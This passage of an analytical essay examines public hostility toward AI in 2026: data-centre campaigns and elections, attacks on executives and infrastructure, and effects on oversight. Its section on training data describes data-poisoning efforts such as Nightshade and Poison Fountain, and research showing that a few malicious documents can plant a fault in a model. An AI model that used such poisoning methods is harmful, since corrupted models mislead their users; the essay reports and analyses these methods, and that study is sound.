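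It is less clear that she will look for a substitute target. Veilleux-Lepage himself notes that a named target helps turn discontent into action, so if nobody is obviously to blame, she might resign herself to the harm, as the Minnesota truck driver did, or blame herself. Researchers could find out which reaction is more common by telling people that a manager, an algorithm or both had rejected them, then recording whom they blamed and what they were willing to do about it.

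Veilleux-Lepage bases his theory on historical analogies and a few recent cases. He does not claim to have tested it, and he warns that it does not predict how often violence will occur. Hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, but only a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He also considers much of the anger legitimate, and argues that treating critics of AI as extremists would make violence more likely. His theory gives little support to the idea that AI systems will be the target. In his account, angry people look for a human being or a building to target because they cannot confront an AI system.

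### AI as a rival group

People could still come to see AI systems as a group that competes with humans. Intergroup threat theory, which the psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan did much to develop, holds that people become hostile to another group when they believe it threatens their own. A realistic threat concerns jobs, resources or safety, and a symbolic threat concerns identity, values or standing. A group that takes no jobs can still arouse hostility if people believe it does.

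Gamez-Djokic and Waytz used this theory to explain their results. People who worried about automation perceived immigrants as both a realistic and a symbolic threat, and these perceptions statistically accounted for the link between that worry and support for immigration limits. People could also see AI itself as both kinds of threat. An illustrator might see an image generator as a realistic threat to her income and a symbolic threat to the idea that art expresses human experience. Compensation could reduce the threat to her income without reducing the symbolic threat.

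But psychologists developed the theory for rival groups of people, who want the jobs and spend the wages. An AI system that takes over a clerk's work receives no salary, and the money goes to its owners. People who understand this have little reason to see the system itself as a competitor. AI agents might seem more like human rivals, because they pursue goals, speak in the first person and may appear in a team's chat under a human name.

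*Partner or Rival?* (Ansari and Ghasemaghaei, 2026) comes closest to testing how workers respond to AI as a competitor. The experiment, with 432 employees, varied how much an AI system's recommendation conflicted with the employee's own judgement, whether the system's goals were cooperative or competitive with the employee's, and whether the decision was critical. More disagreement caused more cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, which made people less motivated to think the problem through and more averse to AI.

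Employees felt more discomfort when they regarded the AI as a competitor rather than a partner, but only when the decision was critical. This suggests that an employer who presents AI as a replacement for staff may create resistance where cooperation matters most. Ansari and Ghasemaghaei based their work on theories of cooperation and dissonance, not on intergroup threat theory. The "conflict" in their title is a disagreement about a recommendation, and aversion here means reluctance to rely on AI, which is much milder than hostility and is sometimes sensible.

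If people came to see machines as a rival group, they might get on better with each other. Psychologists have found that people from different groups become friendlier when they think of themselves as members of one larger group. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* that robots could have this effect, because the differences between two religions look small beside the difference between a person and a machine. They call a sense of closeness with all humans "panhumanism", and report six studies with about 3,312 participants in total.

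In one experiment, researchers gave some people an article saying that robots were taking more and more jobs, and gave others an article calling this largely a myth. They analysed the answers of 323 people who had read carefully enough to pass two checks. From a list of four groups that included immigrants and people of another religion or race, readers of the first article chose an average of 12% as making them anxious, compared with 17% for readers of the second. Readers of the first article also objected to fewer groups as neighbours. In later studies, reminders of robots made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives, and led them to pay people of different races more equally in an economic simulation.

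These effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation in the article experiment. Two of that experiment's three results barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third missed it. The experiment also had no neutral article, so the difference could have come partly from people who read that robots were no threat and then thought more easily of their other worries.

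Jackson and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, who linked worry about automation to more prejudice. One reason may be statistical. In one of their six studies, Jackson and colleagues found that people who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about other human groups. Part of that analysis subtracted each person's average score from their answers, to account for some people being more anxious about everything. But this can also push the correlation downward, because a high score for robots raises the person's average and so lowers their adjusted scores for the human groups. The two teams also asked about different things. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz mostly asked about harm to workers, which brings competition for jobs to mind, while a general reminder of robots may remind people how similar humans are to each other.

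Other experiments suggest that robots may worsen how people treat one another. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes a study in which 195 people watched a humanoid robot either dance or do parkour, then judged proposals such as replacing workers' hot meals with shakes. The researchers linked seeing emotional ability in a robot with greater willingness to treat human employees badly. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* reports on three experiments in which perceived threats from robots somewhat increased people's preference for a more unequal, hierarchical society. The effect was weaker when people believed society could manage robots well.

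The work by Jackson and colleagues is encouraging about relations between people, but it also suggests how AI could become an outgroup. Their mechanism requires people to see robots as "they" and all humans as "we". Seeing robots as different does not imply hating them, and none of these experiments measured whether people wanted to harm or obstruct a machine. But the experiments do suggest that people can place machines in a separate social category after reading a single article, and a political movement could try to build on that.

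Some people already express much stronger feelings about AI. The Institute for Family Studies, a US policy institute, let voters comment in their own words for its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* and received dozens of negative answers. One father wrote that ChatGPT had turned his daughter against her family, and added, "I hate everything about AI." *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that many Americans feel a "visceral passion" that multiple-choice questions fail to capture. The institute did not formally code the answers, so it is unclear from them how common such hatred is. The father's grievance also had nothing to do with income. People may become hostile toward AI systems more easily when they believe a chatbot has harmed someone they love than when they lose a job, because the victim was talking directly to the chatbot.

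### Using AI while disliking it

Most people who dislike AI still use or encounter it. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and other companies have hundreds of millions more. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* found that 98% of respondents to a global survey encountered AI systems at least once a week. AI also tends to rank low among people's political concerns. It came 29th in the US survey that Marginal Revolution discusses in *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026).

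Some people who would rather avoid AI don't rule out using it. King's College London's survey summary, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, reports that 48% of the British public would rather avoid AI and 41% are afraid of it, while 43% say they will use it in the future and 26% say they won't. Those who would rather avoid AI and those who say they will use it could be largely different people. But even if everyone who says they won't use AI is also among the 48% who would rather avoid it, 22% of the public would still rather avoid it without ruling out using it.

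People who use AI do not necessarily approve of it. A translator may use it because her rivals do, and an office worker because the employer requires it. They might resent AI more than people who never use it. But daily use makes it harder to regard AI systems as an enemy group, and it means people would lose something if a movement succeeded in restricting AI. It also gives them an ordinary reason to want AI to be reliable and safe.

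Party also does not neatly separate people who use AI at work from those who don't. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans in a US workforce survey used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025.

Income may divide people more. In Canada, 39% of people with household incomes above $100,000 used AI several times a week for personal reasons, compared with 24% of those below $50,000, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Artificial intelligence, real concerns*. The gap in use at work was even larger. 78% of Canadians expected AI to make people who are comfortable with it more prosperous than those who are not. These figures suggest that Jedlička's "anti-AI radicals" could come from lower-income households, although about a quarter of people in that group already use AI several times a week by choice.

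## What have opponents of AI done since 2025, and why?

Since 2025, opponents of AI have mostly fought data centres, through petitions, council meetings and elections, and few have attacked an AI system. A small number of people have attacked executives, officials or power supplies, and others have damaged robots or tried to spoil the data from which AI systems learn. Whether any of this supports the claim depends on what these people were angry about. A resident who fears a higher power bill and an activist who fears human extinction may oppose the same data centre, but a lower bill could satisfy only the resident.

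### Local campaigns and moratoria

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, tracks local opposition across the United States. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counted at least 142 opposition groups in 24 states. Over two years, opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. The totals then rose sharply:

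| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the first report | $64 billion | 142 |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | $68 billion | 843 |

The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that the number of groups had more than doubled in three months. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called this a structural shift. But the value of affected projects fell by almost half in the next quarter, and only ten more groups appeared. The quarterly figures also vary widely, and Data Center Watch attributed $98 billion of the 2025 total to a single quarter. Most of the value in the first report came from delayed projects, which may still open. Even so, opponents disrupted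 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026, equal to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

TechSpot also reports that more than 500,000 people signed a petition against one proposed project in Tennessee. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only about 3% of participants signed a general petition about AI. The figures are not directly comparable, but people seem to find it easier to organise around a specific site than around AI in general.

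Local governments responded with moratoria, temporary legal halts on building. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), *Coming to a county near you*. New York became the first state to impose a pause itself. An order Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July stops environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes new rules, according to Axios (2026), *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*.

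Hochul said the pause would protect the power grid, land and water supply. New York had four very large data centres in operation and applications for 39 more, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The state legislature had passed a broader moratorium in June. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but its governor vetoed it. New York's order affects a fairly small market. At the end of 2025, the New York and New Jersey area had 657 megawatts of operating data centres, about 6% of Virginia's 11,275.

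The head of a national union of plumbers and pipefitters said the moratorium would kill "good-paying union jobs". His members build data centres, so they gain from the AI boom while other workers fear its effects. This is also a conflict over who gains and who loses, but it divides workers from each other and gives some of them a reason to side with AI companies.

### The November 2026 elections

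Voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, the most on record (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Including votes earlier in the year, voters backed tighter controls on 46 of 47 measures, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). At least 17 of the 46 were outright bans on large data centres.

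These places do not represent the whole country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised. But opposition was common elsewhere too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which large majorities opposed data centres in their own communities.

The results for governor may matter more. The newly elected governors of Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had promised to stop or pause data center construction, and those of New York and Oregon to extend existing pauses. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* that about 40% of the country's planned capacity is in states whose newly elected governors made such promises. On the Thursday after the vote, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% as investors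 prepared for tighter regulation.

Legislatures or courts can still block a promised pause on construction, and most winning candidates favoured something milder than a pause. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined 393 winners of seats in Congress and found that 62% favoured regulation or conditions on development, while 16% favoured a ban or moratorium. Among the Democrats, 23% favoured a ban or moratorium, compared with 3% of the Republicans.

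Cities have continued to act since the election. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November, although it had no applications to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. Not everyone supports a long halt, however. A few weeks before the election, the council in Memphis, Tennessee, rejected an 18-month moratorium on a tied vote and passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5.

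### Reasons for opposing data centres

In March 2026, 71% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* also reports a follow-up survey in which opponents gave their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest had concerns about AI.

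Opponents express much the same priorities on social media. The Soufan Center, which researches security and extremism, spent a year collecting posts about data centres, mainly from X and Reddit. Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that most opposition concerned electricity or water. Fears about jobs and surveillance also appeared, but the Center searched only for posts about data centres, so its findings can't show how common those fears are in discussions of AI generally.

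Whether these grievances are distributional depends on how broadly the word is used. Few opponents complain that AI will take their job or make its owners rich, but many object to losing something so that others can benefit. One story that spread widely in the Soufan Center's data was about a family in Georgia facing the forced sale of their home for a new power line. Data centres would use 70% to 80% of the electricity it carried. The family's loss is concentrated, but it is unrelated to what AI systems can do.

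The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) came close to running the test proposed earlier, of whether a share of the gains would reduce people's anger. It surveyed more than 3,200 adults and asked the 2,642 who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. If people meant what they said, paying that sum to every resident would raise support from about 17% to just under 60%. In a county of median size, the payments would cost $240 million, around 14% of the roughly $1.7 billion value of the average project that opponents disrupted in early 2026.

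Still, 22% of those who did not support a data centre would accept only payments above $1 million, and this group seems to include people who would refuse any amount. The Soufan Center mentions a family of Kentucky farmers who turned down $26 million for part of their farm. The median demand is also far larger than the likely increase in a power bill. In the earlier example, a data centre added $30 a year to each household's bill, so $10,000 would cover the increase for more than 300 years. Some respondents may have named a high price as an opening bid, and others may put a high value on clean water or a quiet neighbourhood.

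The best evidence that AI itself is not the main target comes from a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, at 39% in the summer. People who often used AI were much less negative about it than people who never did, but they opposed data centres almost as much (60% compared with 64%).

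Still, data centres may have given people who already disliked AI something to vote against. In the University of Virginia survey, close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five factors on a list had influenced them, including the development of AI. AI therefore seems to have influenced many people's views, even if few give it as their main reason.

Fortune reported in June 2026 that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents must be reacting to something they have read, heard about or expect. The figure came without the share of all Americans who live near a data centre, so opponents might still be more likely than average to live near one.

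### Attacks on people

On 6 April 2026, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a proposed data centre. According to The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a note at the scene read "no data centers". The note doesn't show whether the writer was worried about bills, noise, jobs or AI.

Four days later, police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. They accuse him of attacking the home of OpenAI's Sam Altman and then trying to force his way into the company's headquarters. He allegedly carried a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, an analysis for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, reports that the document set out threats to humanity's survival that he associated with AI. The Soufan Center says his online history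 progressed from an interest in AI safety to a belief that AI could destroy humanity. He had joined a group that wants to pause AI development, and the group has distanced itself from the attack.

If these accounts are accurate, the most prominent act of violence against the AI industry arose from fear of AI itself rather than a conflict over its gains and losses, although the alleged target was a person who builds it. Compensation for lost jobs would not reduce that fear, but proof that someone had made AI safe might. This is one reason to be careful about treating all hostility as a threat to safety work.

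In May 2026 the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan, where a developer was building a contested data centre, announced her resignation and said she had received death threats. Local officials like her and Gibson are the kind of accessible target that Veilleux-Lepage's theory predicts. The authorities also say they disrupted a plot in June to kill senior officials at a White House event. Data centres' use of water was one of many alleged motives.

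Violent language remains a small part of the opposition. In its year of monitoring, the Soufan Center found hundreds of posts with threatening language, many of which seemed more rhetorical than credible. Most direct threats targeted infrastructure rather than individuals. The centre doesn't publish the total number of posts it collected, so readers can't calculate what share were threatening. Threats also don't reliably predict attacks, since a person who intends violence may say nothing beforehand.

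### Sabotage by anti-technology groups

Some of the violence in Europe comes from networks older than the present AI industry. Lubrano describes a German anarchist group, the Vulkangruppe, that has carried out at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure since 2011. It claimed responsibility for sabotage in January 2026 that cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin. In its statement, the group named the fossil fuel industry and data centres that use large amounts of electricity. In November 2025, an anarchist cell attacked the building site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris, and accused the company of helping with surveillance and war.

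These groups sometimes speak of "techno-elites", which suggests resentment of wealth and power. But the motives Lubrano reports are mainly protecting nature and opposing war and state control. Nobody in his account attacks a site because AI took their job. He finds that such ideas attract people from several political camps. Anarchists have carried out many of the attacks, but "eco-fascists" on the far right have also attacked telephone masts, and some attackers have no known ideology.

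Lubrano distinguishes between attacks on people and attacks on infrastructure. Attackers choose a well-known scientist or executive to set an example for others, and a power line or data centre because the technological system depends on it. In both cases, they regard AI as the latest part of a much larger system that they want to bring down, and don't treat an AI system as an opponent in its own right.

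He sees similar targets and ideas but no coordinated international campaign. He expects more sabotage and warns that the attack on Altman could inspire imitators. His evidence is a list of incidents, and he notes that no comprehensive database of anti-technology violence exists, so it is impossible to tell whether these attacks have become more common or journalists now pay them more attention. One network he describes, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which began in Mexico, claimed 48 attacks from 2011 onwards and has since become less active.

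### Robotaxis and delivery robots

Robots that move through streets are the easiest AI systems to attack. The Soufan Center says people have occasionally sabotaged driverless taxis since Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began offering rides in San Francisco. A common protest is "coning", in which activists stop a car without damaging it. The group that made this tactic famous in 2023 was not mainly made up of taxi drivers. It wanted safer streets and better public transport, and it objected to the cars' cameras.

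More serious damage has often happened during unrest about other issues. In June 2025, people destroyed several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Some protesters distrusted the cars because police can ask for the cars' video recordings. People may also have attacked them simply because they were empty, expensive and nearby.

Drivers have the most to lose from robotaxis, but they have mostly fought that loss through politics. In Boston, the Teamsters union supported a 2025 proposal to require a human operator in every driverless vehicle. This would preserve a job in each car, much as the dockworkers' contract requires an operator for each new crane. Much of the vandalism has come from people with other motives.

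Complaints about delivery robots are more ordinary. In Chicago, residents started a petition in late 2025 to suspend a trial of robots on the city's pavements, mainly because they feared collisions and wanted the pavements clear for people with disabilities. Vandalism of robots is poor evidence of a grievance against AI, because some of it may have no political meaning. When Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed children who had mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, most said they did it out of curiosity about its reactions or because they enjoyed it. About half thought the robot could perceive what they were doing.

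### Training data, slurs and legal personhood

Spoiling training data is closer to the hostility that the claim predicts, because it aims to make an AI system work badly. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. Artists use it to alter their pictures so that a system trained on them without permission learns the wrong things. The team says it wants to make using unlicensed pictures cost companies more than paying the artists.

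This is a distributional conflict that closely resembles the Nottinghamshire knitters' campaign. The knitters broke their employers' machines to get a better price for their work, and artists use Nightshade to damage AI models for the same reason. If AI companies bought licences, artists would have little reason to use it.

Others want to damage AI regardless of what its owners pay. In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers encourage website owners to feed bad data to the programs that gather text for AI companies. The organisers said they wanted to harm machine intelligence because they saw it as a threat to the human species. This is the clearest example here of hostility toward AI systems. But like the alleged attack on Altman, it arose from a fear of extinction, and the organisers reportedly worked in the AI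 industry, so they were probably not among the people who had lost out because of AI.

It is unclear whether such efforts have harmed any major AI system. Developers filter their data and may never use most of what activists spoil. However, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that a small number of malicious documents could introduce a fault into a model, and that the number required was not much higher for larger models. A few skilled people might therefore do disproportionate damage.

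Insults are far more common than sabotage. "Clanker", a term for robots from the *Star Wars* series, spread on social media in mid-2025 as a slur for robots and chatbots. US senator Ruben Gallego used it that summer to promote a bill that would let customer service callers speak to a human. Slurs usually target groups of people, so using one for machines treats them as an outgroup, as intergroup threat theory would predict. But much of the time people use the word as a joke, and some of the jokes reuse racist stereotypes with a robot in the victim's place. No study has shown that people who use the word are more likely to damage a robot or refuse to work with an AI system.

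Some US states have also passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sue. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws came before most of the recent opposition and also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment. Their sponsors were at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about chatbots. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 deals specifically with AI. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent them from marrying or owning property, and keep their owners and developers responsible for any harm the systems cause.

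That last provision gives lawmakers a reason to deny AI personhood even if they aren't hostile to AI, because a company might otherwise try to make its AI system liable instead of itself. These laws treat AI as a separate category, and they could matter a great deal if AI systems ever had interests. But they are very weak evidence that workers' losses have turned people against AI.

### Opposition in other countries

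Data centres have caused disputes in countries with very different economies. Amsterdam has banned new ones until at least 2030, and Germany restricts the largest to two locations because of pressure on the grid, according to the Soufan Center's report on its year of monitoring. Malaysia had its first protest at a data centre construction site in February 2026, over the environment and health. In Aragon, a Spanish region where several US companies have built data centres, people seem to blame their elected officials more than the foreign companies, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly resented the companies' profits.

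A dispute in South Korea is more clearly about jobs. In January 2026, Hyundai Motor presented plans to use humanoid robots in its factories, starting in the United States. Its union replied that no such robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between the union and the company. Like the West Coast dockworkers, Hyundai's workers have a strong union and a profitable employer, so they have more to gain from a contract than from sabotage.

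People in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mainly city dwellers with good incomes, so the true gap may be smaller. This general optimism hasn't stopped people in China from objecting when AI threatens their own trade. In 2024, taxi operators in Wuhan asked the authorities to limit the number of robotaxis, which they said were taking their customers.

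### Has a backlash begun?

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Free Systems, May 2026), Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall argued that a populist backlash against AI had not started. He counted negative opinions as a backlash only if they came with concrete demands for policies that punish the industry.

Hall gave three reasons for his view. First, AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues, and at most 1% of people named it in an open-ended Fox News poll. Second, politicians were not proposing radical measures. The state bills he examined were mostly about child safety and schools, and those on work set modest limits on how employers may monitor or dismiss people. Third, Democrats and Republicans disagreed once pollsters asked about specific economic policies.

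He predicted that the real backlash would come if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and the public had a clear story that AI was to blame. He admits that the number is arbitrary. He based it on research finding that the president's party loses roughly one point of the vote for each additional point of unemployment. A two-point loss would have been enough to reverse the 2024 presidential election. But this calculation estimates when unemployment could change who wins, not when voters would start to demand punitive policies. They could demand them before any election was at risk, or not at all.

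Hall also explains that a backlash could spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbours, relatives and others like them. A plumber whose own work is secure may vote against AI companies because his daughter can't find her first office job.

The November elections are the first large test of his argument. Polling supports his view of voters' priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI. Some who named the economy may have been thinking of electricity prices, but the most common worries in the poll included petrol and groceries.

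The ballot measures are harder to reconcile with his view. At least 17 local bans and a series of promised state moratoria are demands for concrete restrictions, and they came without a surge in unemployment. Democrats in more than 130 federal and state races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Merchant, a journalist who sympathises with the opponents, counts data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the losers of the election.

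Hall partly anticipated this. He noted in May that calls for data-centre moratoria were growing louder, but he saw data centres as only one aspect of AI and was sympathetic to the view that much of the opposition came from a familiar dislike of having things built nearby. The Gallup and Annenberg surveys largely support that view. He expects that after large job losses, people will demand that whole sectors stop using AI and that automation require workers' consent. Illinois and Nevada banned AI from providing therapy in 2025, but those laws predate his essay, and the stated purpose of the Illinois law is to protect people who seek therapy. Members of Congress have proposed stricter federal bills since he wrote, but none has become law.

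If any organised demand or action counts as backlash, the backlash against data centres is large, mostly peaceful and increasingly successful. A backlash over lost jobs has barely begun outside a few unions, and organised hostility toward AI systems themselves is even rarer.

Hall's threshold has not been tested, because unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026. A rise of two points would take it to 6%, the rate that the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected for 2030 if AI progressed rapidly. His second condition may be met sooner, since employers now attribute about a fifth of their announced job cuts to AI. But unemployment may be a poor measure of the relevant losses, since it leaves out people like the clerks who found work at lower pay.

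## Does public hostility weaken human oversight of AI?

Most people who campaign against a data centre will never test an AI system or decide whether to release one, so their hostility can weaken oversight only by changing what employees, politicians and AI firms do. Their hostility could also make all three more careful.

### Workers who fear replacement

Suppose the 80 clerks learn they will lose their jobs in three months. Until then, they have to explain unusual cases to the people setting up the AI service. One clerk knows that a certain supplier always puts the wrong date on its invoices. If she keeps this to herself, the system may repeat the error for years, and nobody left in the office will recognise it.

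Management researchers call this knowledge hiding, which Catherine Connelly and her co-authors defined in 2012 as a deliberate attempt to withhold knowledge that someone has asked for. People may give a vague or misleading answer, pretend not to know, or explain why they can't share it. Alexander Serenko and Nick Bontis surveyed 691 employees of North American credit unions and reported in 2016 that job insecurity made knowledge hiding more likely. In 2022 José Arias-Pérez and Juan Vélez-Jaramillo linked knowledge hiding to upheaval caused by AI and robots, partly through employees' awareness that machines might replace them.

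These surveys rely on self-reports, and a distrustful person might both feel insecure and hide knowledge. They also mostly concern knowledge withheld from colleagues, not from people who install or audit an AI system. But the behaviour is much older than AI. The sociologist Donald Roy worked in a machine shop in the 1940s and described machinists who held back their output because they expected managers to cut piece rates on learning how fast the work could go. The clerk has a similar reason to keep quiet, since her answers help the office to manage without her.

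Companies that sell AI have published more dramatic figures. In a 2025 survey by Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. However, Writer's examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, which doesn't necessarily harm oversight and may be good supervision if the tool is unreliable. Writer also profits when employers worry about slow adoption. The academic surveys are better evidence, though they measure a narrower behaviour.

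Oversight also needs employees to report faults, and fear of losing their jobs may discourage this more than hostility toward AI does. Tahira Probst and her co-authors found in 2013 that workers in the United States and Italy who felt insecure in their jobs were less likely to report workplace accidents. Employees who want to avoid attention before a round of layoffs might also say nothing about a faulty AI system, while those who resent the system have good reason to report its mistakes.

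Trust, rather than hostility, can also make people careless about checking AI output. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort because they trusted it, and they judged job applications less accurately than those with the weaker one.

Hostility can also lead reviewers to reject too many good decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. A trusting reviewer catches 10 of the errors and wrongly rejects 10 good decisions, so half of the objections are justified. A hostile reviewer catches 18 errors but also rejects 200 good decisions, so only 18 of 218 objections, or 8%, are justified. A manager who has to investigate all 218 may start to ignore the hostile reviewer.

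An employer can reduce this problem by making sure that workers don't lose their jobs for being honest. The East Coast dockworkers, whose contract limits automation, also obtained the right to an independent audit of new technology. They can report that a crane works well without giving their employer a reason to dismiss them. The clerks have no such protection, so their employer has less reason to believe their complaints or to assume that their silence means nothing is wrong.

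### How AI firms respond to threats

After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, AI firms had good reason to watch for threats. In September 2026 Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, wrote that Anthropic was also monitoring activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. One piece of evidence was a job posting for an intelligence specialist, whose duties included tracking "global threats" such as activism, terrorism and crime.

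Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment, so its side comes from what the company and its staff had said elsewhere. In a podcast, its security managers said that an outside firm, Samdesk, had given them an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward, and that they then took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. One manager said they wanted to move from reacting to threats towards predicting and preventing them. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch signs of escalation early. On this account, the purpose is to keep staff safe.

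Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime", but the company's quoted remarks don't use that term. Steering an executive around a protest doesn't stop anyone from protesting, and the article describes no case of Anthropic obstructing an inspector or punishing a whistleblower. But the people who expose faults in AI systems are often activists or know some. A researcher who wants to report a danger may hesitate if she thinks the company will record her as a threat.

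Another case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what a firm does. Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had written to its chatbot Claude about buying a rifle and having the company's chief executive "in his sights", but declined to show them the messages, citing internal policy. The man later said he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* adds that police neither arrested nor charged him. It quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who sympathised with Anthropic because a firm that stays silent could be liable if someone then commits a crime. He also thought AI companies would feel more pressure to report too many people "as they become more hated".

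Hostility may also make firms more secretive about their systems. In a letter to Anthropic, the Texas congressman Greg Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for after several cybersecurity incidents and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). He did not blame threats for this, and firms have other reasons for secrecy, such as lawsuits and competitors.

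Opponents' legal tactics could give AI companies another reason to say less about risks. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the November lawsuit against five AI developers, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a passage about catastrophic harm that appears in the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. If plaintiffs can use such statements to shut down a business, its lawyers have a reason to advise against making them. But lawsuits could also lead to more disclosure, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that no journalist or congressman could obtain.

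At least one leading firm has publicly backed more scrutiny. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed compulsory safety reviews by third parties. Supporting a bill commits a company to little before Congress passes it, and a company may prefer a tolerable auditor to a ban. Even so, hostility doesn't seem to have driven the industry into secrecy so far.

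A more ordinary dispute, over pay, may affect firms' security more directly. In early September 2026, guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike, and Anthropic advised its employees to work from home. At a rally, the head of the guards' union asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour. The guards were not protesting against AI, but the pay dispute gave people who help to protect some of the world's most valuable software a reason to walk out.

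### Which US measures would add oversight

American politicians and campaigners proposed very different remedies in 2026. One was inspection, in which someone outside the development team tests a model or examines the company's safety work. Other measures would slow data centre construction or stop the development of some models.

| Measure | Main effect | Grounds its backers give |
|---|---|---|
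| FRONTIER Act, revised | Inspection | Safety |
| MONITOR Act | Inspection and licensing | Safety |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Inspection, with possible limits on development | Safety |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt to construction | Safety, jobs and utility prices |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban and pause, with a new inspecting agency | Safety |
| November lawsuit | Halt to new models | Safety |

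*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

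The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the government's AI testing centre require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use this power to ban AI research that runs without people. An emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

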